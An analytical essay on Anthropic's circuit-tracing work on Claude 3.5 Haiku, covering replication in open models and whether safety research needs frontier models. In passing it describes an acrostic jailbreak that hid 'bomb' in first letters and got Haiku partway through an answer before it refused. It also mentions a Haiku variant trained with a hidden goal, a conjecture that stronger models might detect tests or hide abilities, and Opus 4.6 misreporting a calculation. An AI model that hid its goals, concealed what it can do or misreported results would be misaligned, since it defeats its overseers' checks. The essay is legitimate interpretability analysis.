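Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are private, so nobody outside Anthropic could trace it without the company's help. Anthropic's team had Haiku's finetuning data and included it in the transcoder's training data, which probably helped the transcoder learn features for refusal. Colleagues had built a version of Haiku with a hidden goal and trained autoencoders on it. Anthropic also already had working systems for running Haiku.

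Anthropic could easily have replaced some of what it had for Claude 3.5 Haiku if it had studied an open model instead. Any laboratory can finetune an open model to pursue a hidden goal, and the team's code for training transcoders already worked on a second model, 18L. The finetuning data of another company's chat model was the only thing Anthropic could not have recreated.

Access to Haiku's weights may have been only a convenience. Haiku was already running on Anthropic's systems, and the researchers could ask the colleagues who had trained it questions. Researchers often choose what to study for convenience, so the choice of Haiku is not evidence that they needed it. Anthropic could have set up an open model instead with some extra work.

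Access could also have been a reason to study a Claude model. Only Anthropic's researchers could explain how a Claude model declines a harmful request, whereas any university can study Gemma. Other things being equal, a company adds more to public knowledge by studying models that others can't. This argument is reasonable, but the two papers don't make it.

One weakness in the case for an open model is that outsiders could not easily have traced Gemma's circuits in March 2025 either. They had the weights, but according to Hanna and colleagues there was still no public implementation of the algorithm that draws the graphs, and few groups had the computing or experience to train cross-layer transcoders. Anthropic could have supplied the implementation and the transcoders for an open model, and Ameisen and colleagues had already estimated that training a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take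 a fairly modest amount of computing. Anthropic's exclusive access to Claude's weights can explain why the team preferred a Claude model to Gemma, but not why it picked the smallest one on sale, since Anthropic has the same access to every Claude model.

### How much of the rhyme result outsiders can check

Other researchers can repeat and correct work done on an open model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, so they cannot repeat the study of how it writes rhyming couplets, one of the best-known parts of the Haiku work.

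Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that Haiku chose the rhyme before writing the second line, rather than improvising when it reached the last word. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, and later promoted "rabbit" at its end. In the graph for the word "like", they also promoted features for comparisons.

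The researchers tested this in a single poem by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green", at one position in the text at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The only evidence from larger samples is that they found planned words in about half of the poems and that injecting words into 25 poems worked 70% of the time.

Outsiders can study the published graphs, read the texts that activate each feature, and dispute the labels. They can't measure a feature or repeat an intervention, because that takes both the weights and Anthropic's transcoder. Even the scoring of the 25 poems is hard to check. In a table of successful cases, one line written after an injection of "rabbit" ends in "hare". That line may be included only because the "green" injection worked on the same poem, but readers can't rerun the test to find out.

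Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, write that the Haiku findings "cannot be independently reproduced" because the model is proprietary and the method is so complex. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that Anthropic never published how strongly it steered the model in the line-break experiment. In Jacopin's tests on open models, the best steering strength varied 25-fold between set-ups, so anyone trying to replicate the experiment would have to guess it.

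Outsiders mostly can no longer check how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a given prompt. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the model was retired on 19 February 2026, and requests to retired models fail. Cloud platforms that Amazon and Google operate themselves set their own retirement dates, so the model may have stayed available there for longer. Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that researchers lose access to models they are studying or want to use for comparison. With an open model, anyone who has already downloaded it can keep their copy even if the developer stops offering it. Anthropic has promised to preserve Haiku's weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again.

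### The tools for open models

On 29 May 2025, two months after the Haiku papers, Anthropic made the method available for open models by releasing a library for drawing attribution graphs, with worked examples for Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Two members of its fellowship programme for outside researchers wrote the library, mentored by two researchers who had co-written the Haiku papers. Another organisation, Decode Research, added the method to its website Neuronpedia, where people can draw and explore graphs without writing code. Anthropic said it wanted to make it easier for the broader community to study language models.

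The first Haiku finding to reappear was the two-step route from Dallas to Austin, which Hanna and colleagues traced in Gemma 2 2B. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as Haiku's. The mechanism looked the same in the smaller model, although its answers had lower probabilities. The graph contained features for Texas between the prompt and the answer, and Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, compared with 98% in Haiku. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features at ten times their normal level, the probability of "Sacramento" rose to 30%, compared with 97% in Haiku, and that of "Austin" fell to 9%.

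They also reproduced the separation between a concept and the language that expresses it. Given a Spanish sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto" (basketball). Its graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they suppressed the Spanish features, Gemma continued in English, still about basketball. A 2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a free online service, would therefore have been enough to demonstrate simple versions of two of Anthropic's ten case studies.

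Another advantage of open models, as Goodfire's experiment shows, is that researchers sometimes already know part of the answer. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to complete the date with a later year. Earlier work had traced this ability to neurons that promote years after the first one and suppress years before it. Goodfire found features that promoted large numbers and were active on later dates in ordinary text, one of them even on a date in Roman numerals. But some of these features barely depended on the starting year, and one promoted "62" even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that such a feature may behave differently in isolation than alongside all the others. The mismatch with the earlier work could also mean that transcoders divide up a computation differently from the model itself. Nobody could check results on Haiku this way, because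 no one had worked out its circuits before.

Small open models would not have been enough to study every behavior. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues noted that no one had yet used circuits for a systematic study of refusals, jailbreaks or misleading written reasoning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by one of the library's authors and a member of Anthropic's team, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with the more complex tasks on which Haiku's written reasoning was misleading. This partly explains the delay, because there was little to trace in those models.

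### Rhyme planning in open models

Four studies from 2026 looked in open models for the kind of planning found in Haiku. All four found that information about a rhyme is available early in most models, but they differ on whether smaller models use it to plan.

The broadest study found planning almost everywhere. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They avoided transcoders and used steering vectors, which take much less work. For each of ten families of rhyming words, they recorded a model's activity at the end of 85 first lines. They then subtracted the average for one rhyme from the average for another and added the difference, slightly enlarged, while the model was reading a new poem:

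$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}})$$

Adding this vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the old one without steering. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

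To test whether such wording leads up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line of the poem and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering did about as well as the others. Maar and colleagues conclude that models plan from 1 billion parameters up.

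That may be too generous. The last word of the first line determines which rhyme the model needs, and steering there worked mostly in the lower layers. The vector could have just changed which word the model processed, and that would also affect a model that improvised its rhymes. The test with the missing word is better evidence, but a vector averaged over lines ending in words like "night" and "light" may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound, which would also affect the wording of the next line.

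Steering at the line break is a stricter test, because the rhyming word isn't there. It had a pronounced effect in only two sizes of model, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed this for Gemma 3 27B with a different technique, activation patching. They took pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the model's activity at one position from one run into the other. They counted how often the second line then rhymed with the last word from the run they had copied from. They tested 14 models, with 100 completions for each model and position. The table gives the results of copying the activity at every layer for the two largest models of each family.

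| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word | New rhyme after copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, copying the last word stops working at around layer 30, just as copying the line break starts to work. Five attention heads are mainly responsible for moving the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The 67% and Haiku's 70% measure different things. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme, whereas Lindsey and colleagues counted one particular word, which usually didn't fit the poem's rhyme. The open-model figure also comes from only five pairs of lines.

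Size alone can't explain this pattern, since the largest Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity, and these worked well at the line break in the largest model of each family. Llama and Qwen evidently have the rhyme available there but draw on the last word when they produce it. In Haiku too, a feature on the line break is evidence of a plan only if changing it changes the poem, and Lindsey and colleagues ran that test.

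*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives a more detailed account of Qwen3, because it uses attribution graphs. It treats planning as having two parts, a representation that leads the model to produce a later word and the effect of that representation on the words before it. The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for the planned word contributed to the choice. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and strongly activating them where a model had failed made it more likely.

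In couplets, the Qwen3 models mostly did not plan in this way. Features for the rhyme sound became active at the end of the first line, and attention retrieved them only near the end of the second. Changing these features switched the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the two larger models, but the wording that followed the change suited the new rhyme no better than the original wording did. The models kept track of the rhyme but did little to lead up to it, except in short phrases such as "in the night".

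This conflicts with Maar and colleagues' conclusion, which also covers Qwen3. The different methods may explain the conflict. A steering vector shifts everything in the model's activity that varies with the rhyme, whereas the graph study changed only the features its search rules identified as rhyme features, and those rules missed many. The graph study could therefore have underestimated how far Qwen3 plans.

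Jacopin came closest to repeating Anthropic's experiment, using cross-layer transcoders for four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The models read the first three lines of a poem and had to write the fourth. In Gemma 2 2B, adding features for a new word at the line break made that word the first word of the fourth line in 703 of 720 attempts, but left the rhyme at the end of the line mostly unchanged. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, not from attribution graphs, so this test could have missed a plan held in other features. A second test on Gemma 2 2B instead copied all of the model's activity at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. Jacopin takes this as a limit on how small a model can be and still plan as Haiku does, not as a refutation of the Haiku result.

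Jacopin also found a mistake in the code behind Jacopin's own earlier study. The code had read the model's activity at the wrong point and wrongly reported that certain rhyme features were active. Anyone else could have found the mistake, because the models, transcoders and code are public. If Anthropic's code for Haiku contained a similar mistake, only Anthropic could find it.

Whether the team would have found planning in an open model in March 2025 therefore depends on which one it picked. With Llama 3, it would probably have concluded that models improvise their rhymes. Gemma 3 came out only that month, and Qwen3 came out later. Gemma 2 9B was available in time, and by Maar and colleagues' measure it represents the upcoming rhyme at the line break, though nobody seems to have traced that circuit with transcoders. The team couldn't have known in advance which open models would show planning,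 and it expected to find improvisation in Haiku too.

### Open models in December 2026

Hanna and colleagues' library now supports Gemma 3 27B, the open model most likely to match Haiku. The library lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and finetuned versions, and a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. Outsiders could use the Gemma transcoders to look for features that represent individual planned words at the 27B model's line breaks, and to compare the model before and after finetuning. Support for Gemma 3 is still experimental and runs more slowly than the rest of the library.

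The best open models are much larger and more capable than these. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long ago closed models first reached the scores that open ones reach now. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

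The lag of open models varies with the type of test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones. Published scores may therefore somewhat overstate how capable open models are.

Even the longest of these lags is too short to justify choosing a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku for its capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer Anthropic model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Kimi K3's developer published. The newsletter Interconnects calls Kimi K3 "a true frontier model". A team that wanted to trace a highly capable model today could download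 one.

Kimi K3 would be hard to trace because of its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest model for which the library lists transcoders. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would fill 70 H100 chips, whereas in November 2025 the library was still meant for models that fit on one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* had already named the lack of open transcoders for large models as the main reason so few people trace them. Outsiders now have the weights of near-frontier models, but few groups outside large companies can afford the computing needed to trace the largest.

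Anthropic's private access to its models still matters for questions about Claude. For example, only Anthropic can compare Haiku before and after finetuning to find out where its general concept of a harmful request came from.

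## Whether the choice supports the claim that safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic has maintained since 2023 that it needs to build frontier models to do important safety research. The Haiku papers support this claim less than they first appear to. Anthropic traced circuits in one of its own models, which no outsider could have done, but Haiku was a frontier model in only one sense, and Anthropic's argument relies mostly on a different one.

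### Three senses of "frontier model"

"Frontier model" can mean one of the most capable models, a current model from a leading developer, or a model above some legal or computing threshold.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was not among the most capable models. Anthropic counts it among its smallest models and compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in the *Model Card Addendum* published with Haiku and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The upgraded Sonnet beat Haiku on every capability test for which Anthropic gives both scores. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model Meta had released three months earlier, beat Haiku on all seven tests they share. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku scored 41.6%, Llama 51.1% and the upgraded Sonnet 65.0%.

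Haiku came closer to the best models in software engineering. It solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source programs. The upgraded Sonnet set a record with 49.0%, and the previous Sonnet scored 33.4%. But none of the ten case studies involved programming.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's later GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows some of the models available when the circuit-tracing papers came out.

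| Model | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Closed | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Closed | 134.1 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | Open | 130.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Open | 130.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 127.7 |
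| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Closed | 127.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Closed | 126.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | February 2024 | Closed | 119.7 |

By then, 25 models on Epoch's list had higher scores than Haiku, counting updated versions separately, and seven of the 25 were open. Haiku's confidence interval runs from 115 to 131, so it may have been level with or ahead of Phi-4 or Gemma 3 27B. DeepSeek-R1's interval starts at 135, so it was clearly ahead of Haiku.

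Haiku was more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet, the model in which Anthropic had found features in 2024, but it was further from the frontier because the best models had improved faster. Claude 3 Sonnet was about 9 points behind the top model on the list when the features work appeared, and Haiku was 15 points behind when the circuit-tracing papers appeared ten months later.

Haiku fits the second meaning much better. It came from a leading developer, and its training data ran to July 2024, three months later than the upgraded Sonnet's. Anthropic's safety staff tested both new models across 14 areas of its usage policy in six languages. Anthropic noted that neither model had triggered its full evaluation protocol and promised to keep testing "all frontier models", which suggests that it counted both as frontier models. Still, it treated Sonnet as more important. The American and British AI safety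 institutes tested Sonnet before its release, and Anthropic mentions no such outside testing of Haiku. Anthropic also called Sonnet a "frontier AI model" in the launch announcement.

Training-compute thresholds are the easiest test to apply, and Haiku is probably below all the common ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later finetuning, took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to leave out models below its threshold. If Epoch AI is right that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass $10^{26}$, no model would have met that definition in October 2024.

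The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above that level, including Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Haiku, although it could not rule out another 22 borderline models.

Epoch AI calls a model frontier if it was among the top five by training compute at its release. Epoch's estimates imply that Haiku would have needed about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to make the top five, the same number Epoch estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch based its Sonnet estimate on benchmark scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but it is very unlikely that Anthropic used as much compute to train its small model as its larger one.

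### Anthropic's argument for building frontier models

Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy. It believes that safety research should be empirical, meaning that researchers should test their ideas on real systems. It thinks small models aren't enough for this, because large models differ from them in kind and can change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. It accepts, though, that small models might in principle have been enough for empirical research.

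Anthropic then gives four more specific reasons:

- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level, and may be very hard to study without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. The examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.
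- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow, since the aim is to make future models safe.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic adds in a footnote that customer access to a model isn't enough, because interpretability, finetuning and reinforcement learning all require more. It concludes that it has to develop AI systems itself.

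Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some properties that matter for safety appear only in the most capable models.
2. Studying those properties requires access to the inside of the models.
3. Only the organisations that build such models have that access.
4. Therefore, an organisation that cares about safety should build them.

Anthropic states the claim less rigidly. It acknowledges that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and calls the decision a difficult trade-off. It also builds models because an organisation needs practice at putting new safety methods into real systems quickly, a reason that has little to do with research.

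Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, restated the case in *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on what Anthropic would have to get right. Bowman writes that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". A shortage of compute, a failed pretraining run or a missed change in methods could each make the company lose that access. Bowman also expects most of the necessary work to happen before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. On that view, much useful research uses models that don't yet have the most worrying properties.

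### Whether the findings needed one of the most capable models

The strong version of the claim is that a team has to study one of the most capable models available to learn much about safety. The Haiku papers count against this version, because Lindsey and colleagues found mechanisms behind refusals, invented answers, misleading reasoning and a hidden goal in a model that was well behind the best.

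Anthropic's tests suggest that, for studying refusals, a larger Claude would not have been very different from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly refused 88.0% of toxic messages from real conversations, the upgraded Sonnet 89.2%, and Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, 90.0%. The newer models were better at recognising harmless requests that sound dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku wrongly refused 33.1% of these, compared with 2.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 4.3% for the upgraded Sonnet. Better training probably explains this improvement more than size does, since the smaller of the two newer models did better. Similar behaviour could still come from different mechanisms, so Sonnet's circuits might have looked different.

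One of Anthropic's four reasons, that some methods work only on large models, clearly doesn't apply to circuit tracing. The team developed the technique on 18L, and Goodfire later used it on GPT-2 Small, which is far weaker than 18L or Haiku. Another reason, that some dangers arise near human level, doesn't explain the Haiku work either, since Haiku was nowhere near that level in most respects.

The hidden-goal study fits a different part of *Core views*. Anthropic planned to study traits such as deception by deliberately training them into small models too weak to do damage, and said it would not do this with models capable of serious harm. Marks and colleagues followed much the same plan when they gave a version of Haiku a secret motive, a kind of experiment in which limited capability is an advantage.

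The choice of Haiku gives more support to Anthropic's point about growth. When the team moved from 18L to Haiku, it learned that its transcoders fitted the more capable model less well, even with three times as many features. This is important for anyone who hopes to use the method on still larger models. But researchers need a range of models to learn how a method changes with scale. The largest model extends that range and is especially valuable if the trend changes near the top, but the team learned something from two models well below it.

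The jailbreak study shows how a safety finding can depend on the model being moderately capable. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make a bomb. Haiku spelled out the word and began to answer before it had connected the word with the request. Features that promote grammatical and consistent text then kept it going to the end of the sentence, and it refused only after that. A much weaker model might have failed to solve the puzzle, and a much stronger one might have recognised the request immediately. Lindsey and colleagues warn that jailbreaks are often specific to a model and that different ones probably work in different ways. So Haiku was capable enough for the study, but the result may be a poor guide to how the strongest models fail.

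### A threshold of capability

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that safety research needs a model capable enough to show the behaviour being studied, but not necessarily one of the best. Haiku was more capable than 18L and had richer features, and the written-reasoning tasks in the Haiku case study were too hard for open Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

However, a model's overall capability doesn't reliably predict which mechanisms it has. In the studies of rhyming in open models, changing Gemma 2 9B's activity at the line break strongly affected the rhyme, while doing so in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had almost no effect. Epoch AI scores Gemma 2 9B's capability at 119.5 and that of the 70-billion-parameter models in the Llama 3 series between 119.1 and 126.9. The two studies used different techniques, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign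 that planning appears at a particular score.

Even where a threshold exists, small and open models soon pass it. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about as high as Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model eight months earlier. A year later, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 140.5, about one point below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was eight months older. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had reached 139.6 in the meantime. A researcher who wants to understand a behaviour that first appears in the strongest models can therefore often study it in a smaller one less than a year later.

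Someone who has to decide whether a new model is safe to release cannot wait. Checking a frontier model for problems requires access to that model, almost by definition. For example, Anthropic had to trace Claude Opus 4.6 itself to find out why it misreported the result of a calculation. The case for frontier access is much stronger for auditing than for research into how language models work in general, and the ten Haiku studies were mostly general research.

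In March 2025 the method wasn't ready for serious auditing. Lindsey and colleagues write that it might catch some problems by luck but would very likely miss important ones. If it found nothing wrong with a model, they would lower their estimate of the danger only modestly. Access to a more capable Claude would not have let the team certify that model as safe.

### What a small model can't show

The Haiku findings don't rule out something new in larger models. Haiku's features for known and unknown names look like a simple form of knowledge about what it knows. But Haiku may only be guessing from how familiar a name is, as when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper by other people. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated circuits for knowing what they know.

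If they are right, the difference would matter for safety, because a model with a better grasp of what it knows might also be better at telling when someone is testing it, or at hiding what it can do. Researchers couldn't study the circuits behind these abilities in Haiku if it lacked them. But this is a conjecture, and the Haiku papers provide no evidence for it beyond the simple version they describe.

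Lindsey and colleagues also expect that as models become more capable, it will be harder to guess how they work. A researcher with a good guess can often test it with simple tools, so open-ended methods such as attribution graphs should be most useful on the strongest models, where good guesses are hardest to make. This is a reasonable argument for eventually applying the method to frontier models, but the team's surprise at Haiku's rhyme planning shows that they could still learn a lot from a much weaker model.

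A defender of the claim that safety research needs frontier models could also argue that Haiku was only a step toward studying them. A new method has to be tested on something manageable first, and Lindsey and colleagues call theirs a "stepping stone" that they expect to replace with significantly different methods. Anthropic's later graphs of Opus 4.6 are consistent with this argument. But if researchers can develop and test a method on smaller models and need the largest ones only to apply it, much of the work doesn't require frontier access. An outside group could develop and test the method on an open model, and a frontier developer could then use the results.

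One study of one model can't settle whether safety research needs frontier models. A better test would take a family of models that differ mainly in size, train transcoders for each in the same way, and look for safety-relevant mechanisms that appear only in the largest. If models change suddenly as they grow, as Anthropic believes, some of these mechanisms should appear abruptly. The open Gemma 3 family would be a convenient place to start because it already has published transcoders. But its largest model has 27 billion parameters, so the test wouldn't show what happens in far larger models, where the claim matters most.

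### Access to the inside of a model

The second premise holds up well. Circuit tracing needs a model's weights and activations, so Anthropic is right to say in its footnote that customer access is not enough for this kind of research.

But researchers who need a model's weights don't have to build the model if someone else has released them. Anthropic could reasonably ignore this option when it published *Core views* on 8 March 2023. The best open model on Epoch AI's list was Meta's LLaMA-65B, which was two weeks old, licensed only for non-commercial use, and scored 109.0. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 118.6, and GPT-4, released six days after the essay, scored 125.8. Anyone who wanted to look inside a model as capable as GPT-4 had to work with a company that had built one.

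Two years later the gap had almost closed, from 17 points between LLaMA-65B and GPT-4 to 3 points in March 2025 between DeepSeek-R1 and o1, the highest-scoring model on the list. R1 was also 12 points ahead of Haiku. In principle, a team without any model of its own could have looked inside a model much closer to the frontier than the one Anthropic chose. Tracing R1 would have been very expensive because of its size, but this is a problem of cost and engineering, and building a frontier model costs far more.

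The third premise is therefore true of the best models and of every Claude model, but false of other models slightly behind the best. A model slightly behind the best is usually good enough for studying general mechanisms.

Outsiders can also get some access to closed models without building their own. Two government institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also assessed it. Such testing usually involves giving a model tasks and studying its behaviour, which would not be enough for circuit tracing. But a developer could let outside researchers run interpretability experiments on its computers without giving them the weights. Whether it does so depends more on trust, security and commercial interest than on the research's technical requirements.

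### What Anthropic contributed as an organisation

Anthropic's position as a frontier developer still helped this research. It had access to Haiku and Haiku's finetuning data, an experienced interpretability team, and the money to support that team. This supports an organisational version of the claim, that frontier companies are good places to do safety research, but it doesn't show that the science required a frontier model.

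Money is the least distinctive of these advantages. A well-funded university group or non-profit could raise the money for the computing behind Haiku's largest transcoder, roughly estimated at $370,000. Governments may also pay for some of this work. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support AI research and safety testing. Skilled people are harder to find than money, and few groups outside the large companies could have done the same work in early 2025, whatever model they studied.

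A company that builds frontier models is also better placed to use what it learns. Within a year of the Haiku papers, Anthropic was using attribution graphs in the safety assessment of Opus 4.6. That fits the part of *Core views* about putting research into practice, and it's probably the best evidence for the organisational version of the claim. An outside group could have invented the method but would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to use it on that model.

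None of this is enough to show that a safety-focused organisation should build frontier models, because the benefits to safety would also have to outweigh the harm from adding another competitor to the race. The Haiku papers provide no evidence about the size of that harm. They do suggest that research like this could continue at a company somewhat behind the frontier, because the model they studied was already behind. The company would still need enough income and talent to support the work. *Core views* raises the concern that safety researchers who only study models far behind the frontier will make much slower progress, but Haiku was not as far behind as the models Anthropic had in mind.

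### The dispute over open models

Researchers disagree about where interpretability work should take place, but they seldom debate it directly. Bowman's case for frontier access concerns Anthropic's safety work as a whole. The closest argument within interpretability comes from Templeton and colleagues, who said in 2024 that they studied Claude 3 Sonnet because a method proven only on small models might fail on large ones.

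In 2026, Maar and colleagues objected that outsiders can't fully replicate the work on Haiku's rhyme planning, and Jacopin made the same objection. Both were questioning how reliable the results are, and neither argues that open models can answer every question about safety. A finding from a closed model may concern a more important system, but everyone should have less confidence in it because other researchers can't check it properly.

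By July 2026, open models had become the subject of a political dispute. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning American policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. This put them at odds with researchers and start-ups who consider broad access essential for competition and scientific progress. Axios also notes that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Anthropic has a similar commercial interest in the claim that safety research needs frontier models, because it sells them. That is a reason to examine the claim carefully, although it doesn't make the claim false.

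That month many technology companies signed a letter supporting open models. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed it and had published its own response three days later. In the response, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that the company has ever sought a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, valuable to researchers among others. He disagrees with the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. One of his concerns is that developers find it very hard to put guardrails on an open model or monitor its use, and can't withdraw it after release.

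The conflict here is smaller than it might seem, because Amodei is mainly discussing whether open models help attackers more than defenders, not whether researchers can learn how language models work by studying open ones. On that narrower question, his remark about their value to researchers is closer to the view of Maar and colleagues than to the footnote in *Core views*.

Amodei also wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release. If such tests kept the most dangerous models closed, only their developers and people the developers admitted could study their internals. Policy would then have made the premise that only builders have access true of the models that worry Anthropic most. Outside researchers would need a right of access or an invitation to check the developers' reports about those models.
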